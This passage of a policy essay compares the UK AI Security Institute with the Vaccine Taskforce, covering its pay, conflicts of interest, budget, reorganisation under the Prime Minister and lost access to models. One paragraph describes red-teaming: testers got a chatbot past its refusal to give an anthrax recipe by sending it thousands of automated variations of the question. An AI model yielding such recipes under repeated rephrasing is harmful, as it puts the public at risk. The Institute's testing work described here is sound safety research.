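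Most of the staff seem to be employees. The Institute says its standard benefits are for full-time employees and warns that terms may differ for people on "secondments, and consulting contracts", so it uses both, but apparently as exceptions. It is also exploring staff exchanges with its Canadian counterpart, under an agreement described in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*. Relying mainly on employees is the sensible choice for a permanent body, because secondees take their knowledge with them when they leave after a year or two. Bingham and Dix complained of this loss of knowledge when the Vaccine Taskforce closed.

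Paying these people is a problem because civil service salaries follow grades that were not designed for machine learning researchers. The Institute therefore gives technical recruits a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which is paid with the salary and can be spent on anything. It also pays 28.97% of the base salary, but not of the allowance, into their pensions. For someone earning £100,000 in total, the pension contribution is £28,970 if the whole sum is base salary and £14,485 if half of it is allowance. The allowance thus costs the government less than an equal rise in base salary. It probably also lets the Institute pay researchers more without promoting them to manage a department.

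The Institute gives the amounts for technical jobs in its individual advertisements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it pays less than the private sector even with the allowance, but they think it has been good at drawing technical talent into government. One example is Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard and chose the Institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He leads its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

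Hiring someone like Davies is easier for the Institute than it would be elsewhere in Whitehall, because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Not every post requires security vetting, but the ordinary levels usually require at least two recent years of living in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who arrives from California may therefore have to wait before doing some of the work on weapons or cyberattacks for which the Institute most needs outside experts.

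### Conflicts of interest and leavers

The best-documented conflict of interest is still Hogarth's. He sold his Anthropic shares at their June 2023 value, and the company has since become one of the most valuable in the industry. The Times estimated that the sale cost him at least $10 million in later gains, according to HuffPost Greece's *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια*. Hogarth called the decision very expensive but said neither he nor the British public would have accepted his keeping the shares.

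I think he was right, but the rule is hard to apply more widely. AI companies often pay their researchers partly in shares. Requiring every recruit to sell them would drive some recruits away, but without that requirement, people would be testing products whose success would make them richer. The public register that DSIT eventually produced covers only Hogarth. The Institute's public pages on its organisation and recruitment don't explain what its researchers, who carry out the tests, must declare or sell. The Vaccine Taskforce at least kept a register of its staff's interests, and the auditors could report how many people had declared a conflict.

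The AI Security Institute also has organisational ties to the companies. On the day Kyle renamed it, the government announced a separate agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. The Institute has expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind under a formal memorandum, and it works with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, on the security of voice systems. Some of this is unavoidable, since researchers can't study how developers build models without their help. But the ties worsen the 2023 taskforce's problem of testing companies whose goodwill it needed.

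There seems to be no published count of how many staff have left for the companies they tested. The known cases point in several directions:

- Beaumont returned to the intelligence agency he came from.
- Leung went part-time and joined a university research institution.
- Antony Declercq, who was head of institutional strategy, now works on AI policy at the research organisation RAND Europe, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*.
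- Konstantin Sietzy left a management job at the Institute to build a government investment fund, and then came back as a deputy director.

These people have public biographies and are more likely to be managers than researchers, so their moves are weak evidence of where a typical red-teamer goes next. The most prominent person to move to a company was a politician, Sunak, who created the Institute and later became an adviser to Anthropic.

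### The budget and the grants

The Institute's budget was £66 million a year in June 2026. The New York Times reporter put the government's backing at £360 million, which must cover several years, since it is more than five times the annual budget. Even that total is less than the nearly £530 million that the Vaccine Taskforce agreed, on average, for each vaccine. The annual budget is still large for testing AI. At the article's exchange rate it is worth $88 million, almost nine times the roughly $10 million that the same reporter gives for the equivalent American body in 2026.

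Four days before the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million for the Institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million is almost two years' budget at the old rate, but the article doesn't give the period the money covers. This funding is probably part of the £500 million that 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presents as a single sum for testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks with AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

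The Institute spends most of its budget internally. It describes its grant funding as more than £15 million but does not say over what period. If it paid out £15 million in a single year, that would be about 23% of the budget, or about 8% a year if spread over three years. It has not published a fuller breakdown of spending between its own research and grants. Most of its computing is outside this budget, because the Institute gets priority access to public computers that cost the government more than £1.5 billion.

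The largest known grant scheme is the Alignment Project. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. On 19 February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought the scheme's total funding to £27 million. If the 60 projects received all of it, they would get an average of £450,000 each. It isn't clear how much of the £27 million is the Institute's own money.

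### Does this resemble buying seven vaccines?

The Institute's research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. These are separate problems, whereas the Taskforce's seven vaccines were attempts at the same result. Pfizer's success would have been enough if the other six had failed. If the Institute finds out how to stop models from helping with cyberattacks, it still needs to know whether they can manipulate people.

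The Alignment Project is a better match, because it funds 60 approaches to one broad problem and expects many of them to fail. Even so, a single success may not be enough, because a method that keeps one model well behaved may not work on the next, whereas a working vaccine can be given unchanged to millions of people. AI companies would also have to adopt the method. The 60 projects may also fail for the same reason, as vaccines aimed at the same protein could have.

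*At-risk funding.* In 2020 the government paid for vaccine factories and doses before the trials had finished. The Institute pays for research before anyone knows the result, as every research funder does, but its closest equivalent to at-risk funding is preparing tests for models that don't exist yet. At the launch, ministers gave it the immediate task of building systems to test the models expected the following year. If those models had turned out to be ordinary, much of the effort would have been wasted, but the potential loss was small and the tests could probably have been used for something else.

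The Institute wants recruits who track what influences decisions "and drop work that doesn't". That is a good attitude, but it doesn't tell a manager when a project has failed. The Taskforce had no general formula for this in 2020 either, but when Dix's team advised dropping Imperial's vaccine, it could point to definite weaknesses in the manufacturing plans. The clearest case of the Institute dropping a subject is bias, in 2025. The Technology Secretary announced that decision as a change of priorities, and it had nothing to do with whether the research was working.

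*A measure of success.* A vaccine trial gives an efficacy figure, and the MHRA either approves the vaccine or doesn't. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the Institute "highly effective" and mention the dozens of vulnerabilities it has identified, its recruitment, and other organisations' use of its software. These are good signs, but they measure activity. The Institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, which could mean that the testers are succeeding or that three years of telling companies about their weaknesses has had poor results. A better measure would be how long the red team needs to break each new model's safeguards. The team recently took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. If the time rises from one model to the next while the testers stay as skilled, the safeguards are improving.

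The government does own something closer to an investor's portfolio through SovAI, the £500 million venture capital fund that Sietzy built, but the fund is separate from the Institute's research. According to AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*, it invests to preserve British sovereignty in case AI transforms the economy. Sietzy had previously spent almost ten years at the consultancy McKinsey working on health security and pandemic preparedness.

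### From DSIT to the centre of government

In 2023 Hogarth answered jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The Institute was a directorate of DSIT, so the department's permanent secretary oversaw its money and staff. This was a milder form of the Vaccine Taskforce's arrangement, with a chair who could speak to the Prime Minister and a department that funded the work.

The Institute also had an informal line to the Prime Minister through Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Someone who knew the latest test results could therefore brief the Prime Minister directly. The Institute promises recruits "direct lines to No. 10" in one of its job advertisements, *Expression of Interest- Red Team*. The informal line depended on Leung holding both jobs. When Leung gave up both in September 2026, the government said it would appoint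 a new adviser "in due course".

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and immediately reorganised the government, abolishing DSIT and giving most of its work to two other departments. In the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, the government said that the Institute would move to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* listed the move among the changes made on Burnham's first day.

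Two days later, in *AI to power change at the heart of government*, ministers said the destination was the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two descriptions are compatible, because the new office combines No 10 with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. Neither document specified who the Institute's director would report to in the new office.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the end of DSIT, which it considered a rare example of a well-planned new department. The move has advantages for the AI Security Institute, because many of the dangers it studies concern several departments, and an office that serves the whole cabinet is well placed to reach them all. It also partly addresses Neil Lawrence's 2023 warning that a central unit would learn a great deal but struggle to pass it on. The drawback is that the same office is now responsible both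 for getting AI into public services quickly and for the Institute, which investigates what might go wrong with it. DSIT also had both responsibilities, but it was further from a Prime Minister who wants results.

The Institute's position has changed more visibly in practice than on paper. The Cabinet Office now announces the Institute's work, such as the agreement with Canada, although the Institute's own website still placed it in DSIT at the end of November. On 29 November, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote directly to Burnham as the Institute's directors about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham had the letter published the next day, when he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

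Bingham had a direct line to Johnson but not much contact with him. De Zoete and Burnikell have less formal authority than she did, but for now they seem to have more of the Prime Minister's attention. That could fade quickly, because their access depends on Burnham's interest in the subject. He is the third Prime Minister the Institute has worked under, after Sunak and Starmer, and the first to bring it into his own office, but the next one may not be as interested.

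### The AI Taskforce of 2026

The announcement of 24 July was mainly about another body, the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by Vallance. It is meant to direct the government's AI strategy, spread AI through the public services and help the economy grow. Ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce, which they said had shown what "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" could do. The new taskforce's job is close to the one Sunak's government first intended for its own taskforce in April 2023, before turning it towards safety.

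The government's announcement got some of the history wrong. It described Vallance as best known for "his leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce" and for delivering the vaccination programme. He founded the Taskforce, but Bingham led it from May 2020 and the NHS gave the injections. DSIT told the inquiry that Vallance gave only ad hoc advice after Bingham took over. Founding the Taskforce is arguably a better qualification for his new post than the one the government cited.

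Accountability is not especially clear either. Vallance reports to the Prime Minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the AI Taskforce and attends cabinet. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and shares an office with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. Bingham and Elliott had separate reporting lines in 2020 and managed because they mostly agreed, so this arrangement may work too.

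Other parts of the vaccine model are missing. Vallance had been a science minister until then, so the chair is not an outsider. The announcement contained no budget, deadline or numerical target. The job is also harder to finish than buying vaccines, because thousands of public bodies would each have to change how they work.

The government has announced little about the AI Taskforce since. Leung became its security adviser in September, which gives it a link to the Institute. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said that two government pilots had used advanced AI to find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in public computer systems, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The AI Taskforce was set up to produce results like this, but the pilots may well have begun before it existed.

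### What the Institute produces

The Institute mainly produces knowledge about what particular models can do. In one 2026 evaluation, it compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, with those of closed models, whose developers can block users or withdraw the model.

The researchers found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. After a company demonstrates a dangerous skill in a model it controls, a hospital or bank has roughly the length of this gap before criminals can download something similar. The result rests on two open models and the ranges overlap, so the narrowing is less certain than the latest figure. But the figure gives officials a rough deadline for fixing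 their systems.

The Institute reports the failures it finds in AI models to their developers, who try to repair them and report back. In one session, Davies's team asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of variations of the question until it produced a recipe. The Institute also publishes research, including a large study in the journal *Science* of how AI persuades people, and gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, which several other countries' institutes use.

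Speed matters for the Institute's work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking capabilities. The Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to it, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

### No right to see the models

The Institute got Mythos because Anthropic agreed to provide it. No British law requires a company to show the Institute a model. This had been true since 2023, but it became a practical problem in September 2026.

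On 24 September, Politico, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The Institute had already confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it was released, so the Institute could not test it. Five months earlier, the Institute had been the only foreign government body with access to the model's predecessor, Mythos.

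British ministers and officials lobbied the Americans and the companies, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. On 12 October Narayan announced that the Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

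Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the gap between Politico's report and one in the Telegraph on 11 October, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter. Ministers never confirmed that the Institute had lost access more widely. But 17 days is a long time for testers who published on Mythos in six days, and a company can release a model in that time.

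MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want a law on AI safety and security. They list the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. They propose a new regulator, separate from the Institute, that could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training and block a release. The Institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept.

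There is a good reason to keep the researchers separate from the regulator: companies are more likely to be frank with people who can't punish them. The drawback is that the regulator would need its own experts, who are scarce. Declercq led the government's work on designing such institutions while he was at the Institute, so officials have at least studied the problem.

Parliament could make testing a condition of release, as the MHRA's approval was for Covid vaccines. Such a law would help most with companies that want to sell in Britain. It would help less in a dispute like September's, because an American company caught between the two governments might launch later in Britain. In 2020 the MHRA could insist on seeing the data partly because the companies wanted approval and no foreign government was telling them to refuse.

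Burnham has so far relied on persuasion. On 30 November he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent testing. His government is passing a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the measures No 10 describes cover essential services, data centres and attack reporting, not access to models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the Institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing firms grow, set the standards those firms must meet for government work, and do more research on how to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. They warn it against becoming a research funder or leading the use of AI in public services, because it has too few technical staff. The AI Taskforce now has the job of leading the use of AI in public services, but the Institute already funds some research through the Alignment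 Project.
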